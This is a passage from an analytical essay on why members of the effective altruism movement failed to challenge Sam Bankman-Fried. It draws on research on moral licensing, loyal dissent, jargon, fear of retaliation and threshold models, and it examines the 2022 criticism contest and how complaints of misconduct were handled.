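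Moral licensing may be more useful for understanding the people around Sam Bankman-Fried. Effron and Monin (2010), in *Letting People Off the Hook*, asked participants to judge someone who had done good work and then misbehaved. When the misconduct was blatant, good work in a different field earned some forgiveness, but good work in the same field did not, because the person looked like a hypocrite. For example, participants were more lenient about sexual harassment by a campaigner against teenage drug use than by a campaigner against harassment. When it was unclear whether the person had done anything wrong, both kinds of good work made participants more lenient.

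The complaints about Alameda were ambiguous in this way, since listeners could not easily tell whether the bookkeeping was careless or dishonest, and bookkeeping is a different field from charity. So the leaders who heard the complaints may have been too lenient with Bankman-Fried because they thought he was generous. But the participants judged strangers from short written descriptions, and no one has tested whether effective altruists judged Bankman-Fried more kindly than they would have judged an ordinary trader accused of the same things.

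### Affinity fraud

Affinity fraud is investment fraud that exploits the trust within a group, such as a church, an ethnic community or a profession. The SEC warns investors that fraudsters often belong to the group, or pretend to, and win over respected members who then recommend the scheme without knowing it is fraudulent. The method works because these members are honest, and their friends are right to think they would not lie.

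The best-known case is Bernie Madoff, who ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones, and found many of his victims through Jewish charities and social clubs. When he was arrested in December 2008, he was treasurer of the board of Yeshiva University in New York, which had invested with him through a fund run by another trustee. The foundation of the writer and Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel lost about $15 million. "We thought he was God," Wiesel said afterwards. A cryptocurrency investor later described Bankman-Fried to MacAskill in almost the same words.

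FTX as a whole does not fit this description. More than a million people lost money, and very few of them can have been effective altruists. Madoff also deceived banks and funds with no tie to his community, so shared identity cannot explain all of his success either. Shared identity better explains who worked for Bankman-Fried and who vouched for him. MacAskill, for instance, tried to put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk when Musk was buying Twitter, and says his aim was only to let the two men talk. An introduction like that gives the person introduced some of the introducer's credibility, whether or not the introducer has looked into him.

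Asking more people about Bankman-Fried's character might have revealed some misgivings, but asking about his colleagues probably would not have. Ellison, Singh and Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder, also took part in the fraud and pleaded guilty. MacAskill has heard of no earlier doubts about any of the three. Everyone who spoke to him about Singh had found Singh kind, thoughtful and honest, so a good reference from a fellow member would have been sincere but mistaken.

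MacAskill now thinks that, without evidence to the contrary, people should assume effective altruists are about as honest as others with similar backgrounds. One commenter on his post considered even this too generous, arguing that effective altruists had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds while making up only about a millionth of the world's population. This comparison is much weaker than it sounds, because the 10% rests on one fraud in a very short list, and any small group looks terrible if it is singled out because one member committed a huge fraud. The commenter also mentioned several other cryptocurrency crimes in and around the movement, which would be better evidence if someone counted them properly. Both views rule out the extra trust that Alameda's staff gave one another, so the disagreement hardly affects how closely to check a colleague's accounts.

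### When committed members object

The people who walked out of Alameda believed in the mission as much as anyone. Although a shared mission seems to give members a reason to stay silent, an explanation based only on trust doesn't easily account for their departure.

In *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*, Packer (2008) proposed the normative conflict model. Earlier research had found that people who identify strongly with a group tend to follow its norms. Packer distinguished members who challenge a norm in order to change it (dissent) from those who don't follow it because they are distancing themselves from the group (disengagement). He predicted that strongly committed members would be likely to dissent when they thought a norm was harming the group, because they care what happens to it, while less committed members can simply disengage.

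Packer and Chasteen (2010), in *Loyal Deviance*, ran four studies of dissent among group members. When they asked people about past disagreements in their groups, strongly committed members said they had spoken up for the group's sake. In two experiments, strongly committed members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm the group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals. If this applies to FTX, a loyal effective altruist would react more strongly to a threat to the movement than to customers' possible losses.

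*The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions* describes two further experiments, on the tension between keeping a group stable now and improving it in the long run. Strongly committed members were more willing to dissent than weakly committed ones when the researchers put them in an abstract frame of mind, which draws attention to distant goals. Effective altruists think about distant goals more than most people, so this result suggests they should be unusually willing to dissent. But thinking about distant goals may also discourage dissent if they believe those goals depend on the leader's money.

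Workplace research also gives the model some support. In *Loyal rebels?*, Dahling and Gutworth (2017) studied constructive deviance, or breaking an organisation's rules to help it. Working adults who identified more with their organisation did this more often, but only if they felt a high level of discomfort about how it operated. The model predicts that commitment makes people conform when they see little conflict between their group's habits and some better standard.

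A leader's good reputation could therefore prevent dissent without any threats. *The double-edged sword effect of ethical leadership on constructive deviance* (2022) argues that leaders whom staff regard as ethical make an organisation's rules seem more legitimate, so employees feel less conflict and have less reason to break those rules for the organisation's benefit. This is good in a well-run firm, but when the leader's ethical reputation is undeserved, it makes the most loyal people slower to object.

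A loyal dissenter may not look loyal to other members. In *Redefining Loyalty* (2026), Republicans who backed Donald Trump considered Republicans who supported Kamala Harris less loyal, and more likely to defect, than the Harris supporters considered themselves. There was the same kind of disagreement at Alameda, where the employee who left accused Bankman-Fried of defecting from the team, while Bankman-Fried blamed the people who had left.

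The walkout fits Packer's model fairly well. The managers first dissented, trying to change the firm by offering to buy Bankman-Fried out, and disengaged only when he refused. They thought he was damaging a project that existed to fund charity. West had given up his own company for that project, and after the walkout he told people considering joining why they shouldn't.

Some reasons to leave were less noble. The firm was losing money, and two former employees told the New Yorker that two members of the original team had needed medical attention for overwork, although Bankman-Fried's spokesperson said that one of them had several jobs. The managers would have gained control of the firm if Bankman-Fried had accepted their offer. The experiments mostly measured what people said they were willing to do when dissent had little consequence for them, whereas Mac Aulay lost her job and with it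 her visa.

A bigger problem for the model is that many of those who stayed were also effective altruists, so commitment alone cannot explain who left. Experience may be part of the explanation, since Fox Business described the dozen or so people who remained as less experienced. *Voices of Loyal Members*, a 2025 paper on speaking up at work, interprets Packer's model to mean that committed members often have high status, which gives them the confidence to object. A co-founder who had run CEA had far more status than a junior trader in a first job.

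Ellison is the hardest case. She was committed enough to debate frugality on the movement's forum, and by 2022 she ran Alameda and knew far more than the early managers had. According to CNN, she testified that she had given lenders "dishonest" balance sheets that hid billions of dollars taken from customers. She said nothing publicly until the firm collapsed, and then felt "overwhelming relief" that she no longer had to lie. Packer's model might explain her silence if she thought exposure would hurt the cause more than the fraud did. But she had committed crimes herself and had dated Bankman-Fried on and off, and either fact could explain it without reference to the mission.

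In the spring of 2018, Bankman-Fried was losing money meant for charity, so a committed member could help the cause by confronting him. In 2022 he was funding the cause, and an equally committed member could think that confronting him would damage it. This contrast suggests that members of a mission community are less likely to challenge a leader who seems to be succeeding than one who is failing. That makes the most harmful frauds harder to catch, because a fraudster who seems successful attracts more money and can do more harm.

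It would therefore help if checks on a leader did not depend on someone deciding that he is a threat. West concluded that relying on people to notice warning signs was fragile, and preferred checks that run by default. At early Alameda, where everyone was on the same team, asking to see the accounts could sound like an accusation. If an outside accountant examines the accounts every year, regardless of what anyone thinks of the leader, nobody has to choose between being loyal and asking to see them.

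## Shared jargon and the rules of acceptable criticism

A question about the accounts can sound more or less disloyal depending partly on its wording. Effective altruists share a large vocabulary, taken mostly from economics, philosophy and probability theory. It saves them time and shows who belongs, but it also affects which objections sound competent.

### What the words do

"Updating" is the everyday name for revising a belief according to Bayes' rule. When Jonas V halved his estimate of the annual risk to FTX's customers, he could fairly have said "I updated", because he could also give both figures and his three reasons. Without figures, a listener learns very little from the word. Someone who has "updated towards trusting him" may have moved from 30% to 35% or from 30% to 90%.

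The word "update" can also make a feeling sound like a calculation. After somebody leaked the leaders' Slack messages to the New Yorker, one commenter in the forum thread *Insider EA content in Gideon Lewis-Kraus's recent New Yorker* wrote about having to "update against how open I am" with other effective altruists. In ordinary English, the commenter felt betrayed and would be more guarded.

The phrase "high expected value" implies a calculation that the speaker may not have done. Calling a warning "low expected value" also leaves unstated whose losses count, and that decision alone can determine whether speaking up seems worthwhile.

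"Value-aligned" describes a person believed to share the movement's goals and ways of reasoning. The term is somewhat useful to employers, since a recruit who already accepts the goal needs less persuading. About ten anonymous effective altruists complained in 2023 that in practice it means accepting a whole package of philosophical and political views. Under either definition, people can't judge from the label whether someone keeps honest accounts, and calling a critic "not value-aligned" doesn't show whether the criticism is true.

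Fluency in the jargon can also bring in money. Abraham Rowe (2022), in *Critiques of EA that I want to read*, wrote that charities find it harder to build relationships with the movement's funders if they don't know "a large EA vocabulary". *The biggest risk of free-spending EA is not optics* passes on hearsay that a few of the right words were enough to get free things. If that is partly true, the vocabulary is a poor test of character, because a fraudster can learn it in a few weeks and an honest accountant may never bother. Bankman-Fried already knew it from his years in the movement.

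A comment under Rowe's post shows how wording can determine whether people consider an objection. The commenter wanted to read left-wing criticism of effective altruism but found "bednets are colonialism" infuriating. The commenter preferred a version in "EA-speak", which said that rich Westerners have a bad record of helping poor Africans, so effective altruists should start with "a skeptical prior", meaning a low initial estimate of success. The commenter was exaggerating the style for fun, but the translation has an advantage, because people can look up the record and argue about it. It also leaves out part of the objection, since someone who calls bednets colonialism may be asking who has the right to decide what Africans need, and a good success rate would not answer that.

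### From a lie to a PR risk

"PR risk" can change a warning even more. In April 2018, Alameda's executives wrote that Bankman-Fried would lie for his own gain, that he was misreporting numbers, and that he was failing to tell investors about poor performance. In the vocabulary of the July 2022 Slack message, the same warning might read:

> In some circles Sam has a reputation for being loose with numbers. That poses PR concerns for us whether or not it's true, and could be a major vulnerability. I assume the PR people are mitigating it.

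The executives accused a man of doing something that an accountant could have checked. The invented version describes only what unnamed people think of him, so it would be accurate even if they were wrong. It also leaves out the investors, so the movement is the only possible victim. Readers would naturally respond by preparing a statement, whereas the original accusation would have led them to examine the books. The words "whether or not it's true" are the most harmful because they make the main question irrelevant. The contributor used a similar phrase in the real message, describing Bankman-Fried's reputation as a problem "whether or not he's found guilty".

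The first of the contributor's three posts, which quoted the official's remark about committing "a lot of crime", was much closer to an ethical warning than the last. The second mentioned lawbreaking and then turned to PR, and the third did not mention crime. The setting may explain this shift better than habit does, since anyone posting in a channel about the movement's reputation would naturally explain how the news affected it.

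People can care about their reputation without ignoring ethics. A commenter on *Insider EA content in Gideon Lewis-Kraus's recent New Yorker* thought the term "PR" was more corrosive than "reputation", because people who talk about reputation accept that outsiders can form justified opinions of them. A leader who thought in terms of reputation would want to know whether the official was right. The same commenter was troubled that the leaked messages said so much about PR and so little about moral limits, although a journalist had chosen which messages to print.

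### Loaded language

Robert Jay Lifton's *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) is the classic account of how a group's vocabulary can stop people thinking. Lifton, a psychiatrist, interviewed people who had gone through political re-education in Communist China. He called one feature of it "loading the language". It typically produces thought-terminating clichés, short, confident phrases that reduce a complicated problem to a verdict, leaving nothing more to discuss. For example, the re-educators used "bourgeois mentality" to dismiss people's wish to express themselves or consider other ideas.

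Most EA terms are shorthand for a longer argument. The simplest way to tell shorthand from a thought-terminating cliché is to ask the speaker for the full argument. Someone who says that a grant has high expected value should be able to give probabilities, which the listener can then dispute. Someone using a cliché has no further argument to give, and a person who asks for one looks naive or disloyal. The same term can be used in both ways. "She isn't value-aligned" is shorthand if the speaker goes on to explain which goal she rejects and why the job requires it, but it ends the discussion if it is the whole reply to her complaint about the accounts.

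TIME's sources remembered concerns being dismissed in 2018 in ordinary English, as start-up squabbles or one person's word against another's. People say such things in any office, but when it is one person's word against another's, that is a good reason to ask a third person to look into it.

Wiblin used a similar phrase on Slack in August 2022, when he complained about the New Yorker's profile of MacAskill, which had mentioned disagreement within the movement about Bankman-Fried's rise. He wrote that such profiles focus on relationships and "'she said / he said' reporting of disagreements" rather than on whether a person's ideas are true and important. "Our great virtue is being right", he added. Asking whether ideas are true and important is a sensible way to judge a philosopher's work, and one commenter thought most people would agree with Wiblin. But it is a poor way to judge a donor's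 honesty, because a dishonest donor's ideas may still be true, and former colleagues can often offer little evidence except their word against his.

### Experiments on jargon

No study has measured whether jargon makes effective altruists less likely to dissent. Researchers have studied who uses jargon and how it affects readers, mostly among students and the general public.

Brown, Anicich and Galinsky (2020) ran nine studies of status and jargon for *Compensatory Conspicuous Communication*. They analysed the titles of 64,000 dissertations and found more jargon in those from lower-status universities. They also ran experiments that put people in high- or low-status positions, because universities differ in many ways besides status. In one, participants imagined pitching a start-up, and those who faced more prestigious rivals were more likely to choose the pitch full of jargon. Low status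 also increased jargon in live conversations. People in low-status positions seemed to use more jargon because they worried more about how the audience would judge them than about being clear.

If this applies to effective altruism, newcomers and junior staff would use the most jargon, while leaders would have less need for it. A forum full of jargon would then be weak evidence that leaders impose it. Matthew Warren, who edits a research digest for the British Psychological Society, pointed out that the studies left open whether jargon convinces anyone of the speaker's status. In Columbia Business School's *People who lack status are more likely to use jargon*, Brown mentioned other research in which listeners were more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when a low-status speaker used them. A junior employee who words a warning in the approved style could still be ignored.

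Jargon also puts outsiders off. Shulman, Dixon and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, had 650 adults read short passages about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. Some passages used jargon and others made the same points in everyday words. The jargon made the passages harder to process. It also made readers identify less with the science community, which in turn lowered their interest and their confidence that they had understood. Letting some readers look up definitions did not help.

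In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) analysed the same participants and found that jargon made them more resistant to persuasion. Shulman explained in Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* that people who struggle with a text start to argue against it. A glossary alone would therefore probably not have drawn outsiders into a forum debate about FTX. An auditor or regulator might be harder to discourage than these readers because they are used to another profession's jargon.

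Yet jargon can also make an incomplete explanation more satisfying, even when it makes the explanation harder to understand. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports this effect in nine experiments with 6,698 people. Readers were more satisfied because they assumed that the unfamiliar terms filled the gaps. This is compatible with Shulman's result, since a reader can lose interest in a subject and still believe that the expert has explained it. Jargon's effect on satisfaction shrank when people tried to write an explanation themselves. Someone who had tried to put into their own words how Alameda's money was kept apart from FTX's might have noticed that they couldn't explain it.

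### Insiders, outsiders and "EA judo"

The social psychologist Matthew Hornsey has found in a series of experiments that people take criticism of their group better from a member than from an outsider. In *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (2004), Hornsey and Imani showed Australians negative remarks about their country, attributed either to a fellow Australian or to a foreigner. Participants reacted more defensively to the foreigner, and it made no difference whether the foreigner had lived in Australia. The critic's motive seemed to matter more than their knowledge, because participants thought a fellow Australian was more likely to be trying to help. Hornsey later found that insiders lose this advantage if they do not seem to care about the group.

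The managers who left Alameda in 2018 were insiders, so effective altruists should have found them easier to believe than a journalist or a regulator. But some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of old disputes at CEA. If they doubted that she meant well, they may have been hardly more willing to believe her than an outsider. Hornsey's participants, however, were judging remarks about a whole nation, and people may react differently to an accusation against one leader.

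Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer who is not an effective altruist, described a common response to outside critics as "EA judo". For example, a critic says that malaria nets are a mistake because scientific research would do more good. The effective altruist replies that the movement is committed to doing the most good, not to nets, so the critic has joined the project and should bring evidence. Nielsen admired this willingness to revise answers, which he compared to science. But he thought that a movement that has to respond this way too often should look for something wrong in its principles. He wrote that many critics accept the aim of doing good better but doubt that EA institutions can live up to it.

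The reply is fair when people disagree about causes, but much less useful when someone complains about a leader. An effective altruist can agree that trusting the wrong donor does harm, and that good effective altruists would therefore choose donors carefully, without questioning the principle or making anyone responsible for checking the donor.

### What the 2022 contest rewarded

Critics say that the movement accepts criticism of its methods but resists criticism of its leaders and their power. Defenders can point out that critical posts often score highly on the forum, though a high score shows only that readers liked the post. One user told the critic Carla Zoe Cremer that her three posts and 28 comments had earned 1,203 points. In the same thread, Cremer said that she had proposed reforms to MacAskill, who was busy and promised to forward them to his team. She said she heard nothing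 more.

Defenders also cite a contest for criticism of effective altruism. Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) launched it in *Announcing a contest* with $100,000 in prizes, partly in the hope of breaking pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately doubt something but each wrongly believes the others do not. The money came from Bankman-Fried through an FTX Future Fund programme. The contest drew 341 entries, and 31 shared $120,000.

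The judges rewarded criticism of powerful organisations. They gave $5,000 to an entry about failings in CEA's community-building work, although CEA helped to run the contest and several judges worked there. They gave another $5,000 to a critique of $200 million in grants by Open Philanthropy, whose chief of staff was on the panel. Nielsen's essay also won $5,000, and several judges began using the phrase "EA judo", which a sceptic might see as a way of absorbing his criticism.

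Vaintrob and colleagues cautioned contest entrants against criticising a specific person's actions or motives, especially without asking that person first, and said that speculation about character was "rarely helpful". They suggested taking complaints unsuitable for publication to CEA's community health team. These rules were reasonable for a public contest, since cash prizes for accusations would attract malicious ones. But they discouraged the kind of criticism that mattered most about FTX, and sent complaints to a team ill-equipped to examine a business.

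Some entries did deal with the risks of depending on donors. *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, published on 31 August 2022, the day before the deadline, was written under a pseudonym by someone with no affiliation with the movement. It named Bankman-Fried and argued that effective altruists had an incentive to protect his reputation, play down criticism of him and censor themselves, and that any scandal around him would inevitably damage the movement. It also said that 80,000 Hours had a conflict of interest when it praised him. The entry won no prize, but one judge, after some hesitation, listed it among those worth a look.

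*Ways money can make things worse* won $1,000. It describes an imaginary grantee who worries about the movement's direction but fears that saying so too loudly would make more grants harder to get.

Neither entry accused Bankman-Fried of dishonesty, and none of the published winners was about his conduct. Under the list of winners, a commenter asked why nobody had examined whether his fortune came partly from fees on scams and money laundering. Someone replied with a link to the pseudonymous entry, which did not investigate the question. Outsiders cannot check every entry, because about 105 arrived through a form and the organisers published no full list.

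A prize for the pseudonymous entry would not have exposed the fraud, since its author had no inside information. It might have led charities to disclose their ties to Bankman-Fried or to rely less on his next grant. One reader later complained that the contest "utterly failed to do one iota of good" in stopping FTX, though few essay contests could have stopped the fraud.

Even sympathetic writers disagreed about which criticism the movement resists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz entered an effective altruism criticism contest with *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, which praised the organisers for paying for public criticism but faulted their terms. In his later summary, the movement wants criticism in "narrow friendly ways" and discourages challenges to its core. The blogger Scott Alexander recalled on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) that he had argued roughly the reverse, that organisations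 welcome sweeping criticism more readily than specific criticism.

The results don't fit either view very well. The judges gave their largest award, $25,000, to detailed work on the spreadsheets of the charity evaluator GiveWell, but they also rewarded broad essays like Nielsen's. An accusation that a donor keeps poor financial records is as specific as a spreadsheet error, but it names a person, which the rules discouraged.

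*What I learned from the criticism contest*, by a judge who read 170 entries, reports that the entries made dozens of new points but that most people repeated old ones, some from 2011. The judge saw three possible explanations: the movement ignores its critics, the critics don't read earlier work, or there are only a few basic criticisms to make. The judge announced a public "bug tracker" to help tell these explanations apart and keep valid criticisms visible. Unlike a prize or a high score, such a record could show whether anyone had acted on a criticism.

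The judges could reward only criticism that people were willing to submit. In *Critiques of EA that I want to read*, which won $1,000, Rowe wrote that people are "pretty justified" in being afraid to criticise the movement's leaders. Rowe left out a handful of critiques that Rowe thought were fair and important, because publishing them could harm Rowe or Rowe's employer.

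## Social ties, fear of retaliation and private doubts

Rowe worried about an employer as well as a career, which makes sense in a community where the same people turn up in several parts of one's life. An effective altruist's boss may also advise the fund that pays the employee's rent, know the next employer well, or be dating a housemate. An accountant who offends her boss at an ordinary firm may lose her job, but she keeps her flat, her friends and her chances of finding work elsewhere.

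Suppose someone values a job at 30 points, career prospects at 30, friendships at 30 and a home at 10, and sees a one-in-ten chance that a complaint will turn a leader's circle against them. By speaking up, they would lose an average of 3 points if only the job depends on that circle, but 10 if all four do, even if the leader is no more vindictive.

### Leaving or complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in 1970. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty delays exit and so gives voice more time to work. In a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman explained that he had generally assumed exit was no burden unless people felt loyal, whereas voice took time, effort and perhaps money.

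People who study existential risk, meaning threats such as human extinction, cannot easily change funders. Kinstler (2022) reports in *The good delusion* that Open Philanthropy had given more than $35 million to CEA since 2017, more than $10 million to 80,000 Hours and $7.6 million to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. It had also given $12 million to the Global Priorities Institute since 2018. Someone who left one of these organisations for another would still work for a group funded by Open Philanthropy.

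People who would lose too much by leaving have more reason to fix what is wrong, but nobody will believe them if they threaten to go. If the leader's friends retaliate, they may also lose as much by complaining as they would by leaving. The managers at Alameda used the threat of leaving to demand change when they told Bankman-Fried that they would quit unless he resigned. Such a threat works only if the leader does not want to lose the people making it, and Bankman-Fried rebuilt the firm without them.

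Their exit also removed his critics. Hirschman observed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so those who remain complain less. Donors can leave more gradually than employees. Ben Chugg, who came to Oxford partly because of effective altruism, published his objections to its focus on the far future and then withdrew. Kinstler reports that he still donates to some of its branches and volunteers for them.

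### What Bankman-Fried's colleagues feared

The early Alameda employee who kept quiet pointed to people's hopes of later EA jobs but did not describe any threat. MacAskill's friendship with Bankman-Fried could have discouraged people from speaking up without MacAskill knowing it.

One person who did warn others told TIME that Bankman-Fried openly used his influence when people challenged him: "It was like, 'I could destroy you.'" According to this person, he also said that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him and that nobody would believe his accuser. The words "it was like" suggest a paraphrase, the source is anonymous, and Bankman-Fried did not answer TIME's questions.

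If Bankman-Fried did say this, he may have been partly bluffing, since Karnofsky seems to have believed at least some of what former staff told him. But the people Bankman-Fried was intimidating had no way to know that. Karnofsky could have weakened the threat, without accusing anyone, by telling the former staff that he took them seriously.

TIME's sources asked for anonymity when Bankman-Fried had already lost his power and was facing criminal charges. Some may only have wanted to stay out of the case, but those who feared professional retribution must have expected it from someone other than him.

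Many of the people Kinstler interviewed also asked her not to identify them, because they thought the community might cut their funding or offer them fewer jobs. A CEA spokesman denied that it would. The requests for anonymity are good evidence that people feared retaliation, but not that it happened. Researchers have measured how often whistleblowers elsewhere suffer for speaking up, but the evidence about effective altruism is mostly testimony.

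### The reception of *Democratising Risk*

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp used their own names when they described what happened to them. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that existing approaches to studying existential risk were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase harm. It criticised ideas, which should have been safer than questioning a donor's honesty.

More than 20 people reviewed the paper, and Cremer and her co-author had chosen about half of them because they expected scepticism. The published version was the 28th. In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that the two had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over disagreements about whether to publish at all, whether funders might drop them or their institutions, and whether the scholars they criticised would be upset.

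Many effective altruists gave careful and respectful comments. Others said the community welcomed criticism, then tried to stop the pair from publishing theirs, largely because they feared offending funders. Cremer wrote that these were often senior scholars. She thought the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism, though this was only her impression from a small group.

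In the comments, by contrast, MacAskill said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to fund in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas, though he had only skimmed the paper. A grantmaker wrote that such criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" in their own funding decisions. Another commenter said that whoever had warned the pair about funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy".

Cremer had not accused Open Philanthropy of punishing anyone, and she wrote in the discussion that her own experience with its staff suggested the opposite. She worried about people lower down who influenced junior researchers' jobs and funding, and who acted on the assumption that the foundation would react badly to criticism. A funder can therefore sincerely welcome criticism while other people suppress it on the funder's behalf. A general promise of tolerance may not help much unless the people advising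 junior researchers believe it.

One commenter blamed the paper itself, saying it tried to cover too much and often asserted things without arguing for them. The commenter also asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined". Outsiders cannot easily tell, because Cremer withheld the reviewers' names to protect their privacy. Poor arguments could explain harsh reviews but are a less convincing explanation for warnings about donors.

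Cremer still had some institutional support after the paper came out. According to Kinstler, the Future of Humanity Institute was funding her doctorate in November 2022, almost a year later. An ordinary reader, however, posted a thinly disguised story about her that questioned her motives and ability. Another user called the story character assassination but refused to give a real name, having seen how its writer treated people in public.

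### Doubts that people keep to themselves

Many effective altruists privately thanked Cremer and Kemp for "standing in the firing line". Some said they had independently reached the same conclusions but asked the pair not to name them. This looks like pluralistic ignorance, in which people share a doubt without knowing that others have it too. The 2022 criticism contest was partly meant to overcome this problem.

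A clearer example is a critique of more than 20,000 words that about ten effective altruists published anonymously in January 2023. They wrote that each had reached most of the criticisms independently, then discovered through conversation that they were not "the only one". Some had been concerned since 2017, but the discussions that led to the document did not happen until the summer of 2022. They had written most of it before FTX collapsed.

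The critics stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers, their funding and their access to the community. Most lived on insecure grants or savings. They believed prominent funders were sincere in promising to tolerate criticism, but did not think it safe to rely on that promise, because they saw few grants going to radical critics and knew how closely connected the funders were.

People who wrongly think they are alone in a doubt may speak up when they learn that others share it, though those afraid of losing a grant may still keep quiet. Cremer saw such reluctance in 2019, when she asked friends in the movement about its secrecy and deference to hierarchy. Kinstler reports that many shared her concern, but most would not say so publicly even after learning that she agreed with them. Cremer published her own criticism in July 2020, and it became one of the forum's most-read posts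 that year.

In reply to the January 2023 critique, one researcher argued that effective altruism was unusually open to criticism, and asked which critics besides Cremer and Kemp had suffered serious consequences. The anonymous authors answered that fear stops people from publishing, so there would be few examples. But there would also be few examples if hardly anyone had doubts. An anonymous survey could help distinguish these explanations by asking members what they think and what they believe other members think. If pluralistic ignorance is common, the two sets of answers should differ widely.

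People also keep quiet for reasons other than fear. A few days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Deogin (2022) asked in *Some important questions for the EA Leadership* whether grantmakers had ever rejected people for disagreeing with the movement. Habryka, who had evaluated grants at EA Funds, replied that he had seen "basically nothing" he could call punishing dissent, either there or at Open Philanthropy. But he thought some people reacted badly to ideas expressed in unfamiliar language, and that this contributed a lot to conformity.

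Habryka then said that when Wiblin's podcast presented Bankman-Fried as frugal, he drafted a note asking why Wiblin had told that story despite knowing about the expensive apartment and the private jet. He didn't send it because he decided it was too angry and assumed that Wiblin already knew, which Wiblin later denied. Habryka wished he had sent the note, because it might have led Wiblin to notice that something was wrong.

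### Ten doubters

Whether a whole group speaks up can depend on small differences in how many others each member needs to hear first. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied decisions such as joining a riot or a strike, which become less risky as more people join. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it. A researcher on a short grant probably has a higher threshold for speaking up than one with a permanent job.

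In a hypothetical community, ten members doubt their leader. One will speak up alone, another will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, up to a tenth who will speak only after the other nine.

1. The person who needs nobody speaks.
2. The person who needs one other joins in, which makes two speakers.
3. The person who needs two others joins in, and this continues until all ten have spoken.

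Now suppose the person who would speak after one other person had spoken waits for two instead, perhaps because a grant is up for renewal. The first person still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so nobody follows. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of speakers falls from ten to one.

An outsider would see the first group as rebellious and the second as loyal except for one eccentric member. Granovetter imagined newspapers making this mistake about two nearly identical crowds, and he warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does.

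Protecting one more person can restore the chain. Suppose any one of the nine silent doubters gets a secure job elsewhere and would now speak even if no one else did. Two people then speak, those who were waiting for two join them, and eventually all ten speak. Protecting the person who was already going to speak would not bring in anyone else, although that person may still deserve protection.

Anonymity can also work. If it makes speaking safer and lowers everyone's threshold by one, the people who needed two others to speak first now need only one, and all ten speak. But readers cannot tell whether ten anonymous posts come from ten people. If the doubters count each anonymous speaker as half a person, the first speaker is not enough to bring in anyone else. The doubters could instead give their names to someone they trust, who publishes the list only when all ten have signed, so nobody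 has to go first.

The walkout from Alameda partly resembles this model, since four managers confronted Bankman-Fried together and many other staff also left. But the other staff had seen much of the same evidence and might have left anyway. The model also requires people to know who has already spoken. Most of the later warnings about Bankman-Fried were private, so they did little to reassure the next person with doubts.

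### Complaints about sexual misconduct

Overlapping ties also affect people who report being harmed. In February 2023, TIME published the accounts of seven women connected to effective altruism who said they had experienced misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Many of the women TIME interviewed wanted anonymity because a small number of people and organisations controlled the best jobs. One said that an influential man who directed promising students towards such jobs had arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview, and that she was surprised to find she was expected to stay at his home. Any complaint about her host would have been about someone who could help her career.

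In late 2021, a woman accused her ex-boyfriend, who helped run a shared house in San Francisco, of sexual misconduct. He denied it. About a third of the residents were effective altruists. His female co-leader told the residents about the accusation and recommended that he step down. Both women said the residents then turned on the co-leader.

The residents discussed the accusation in a shared document. One wrote that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, which implied a 27% to 96% chance of living with someone who had "done something horrible". At those rates, this is the chance that at least one of about 31 randomly chosen people has committed an assault (1 − 0.99³¹ is 27% and 1 − 0.9³¹ is 96%). The calculation leaves out the accusation, which was evidence about one particular man.

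A mediator from the community then tried to resolve the dispute. The female co-leader said the mediator told them never to go to the police. The mediator told TIME that people had misrepresented her words and that she believed the women. In another case, the mediator was dating a man while advising both him and the woman who had accused him of sexual coercion, although she did not consider this an official mediation. The accuser said friends soon began cutting her off in similarly worded messages. An adviser from outside the community would have been less likely to have this conflict of interest.

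Many people did report problems to CEA's community health team. Julia Wise, who worked on the team, told TIME that she had received roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. That makes about 140 complaints, but the movement has no membership list, so nobody can calculate a rate to compare with the rest of society. Wise questioned whether the movement itself was responsible. After TIME's article appeared, a team member publicly explained how the team had responded to the reported incidents.

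Wise wrote in August 2022 that she weighed the harm to an accused person if a complaint was inaccurate against the harm to others if it was accurate. She preferred to restrict people privately, which protects someone who may be innocent. But it also means that another victim who is waiting for someone else to speak will not know that anyone has.

Women who spoke publicly sometimes met a hostile response. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan wrote on the forum in November 2022 that the movement's culture was hostile to women and that men controlled most of its funding and opportunities. One commenter called her post "bigoted" against people with several partners, another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment", and she took it down.

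The mission can also make misconduct seem unimportant. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* quotes a woman in the rationalist scene, which overlaps with effective altruism. She said that when she asked about stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders, her peers dismissed them as minor flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. The argument for keeping quiet about a donor is similar, but the benefit at stake is the donor's money rather than the leader's work.

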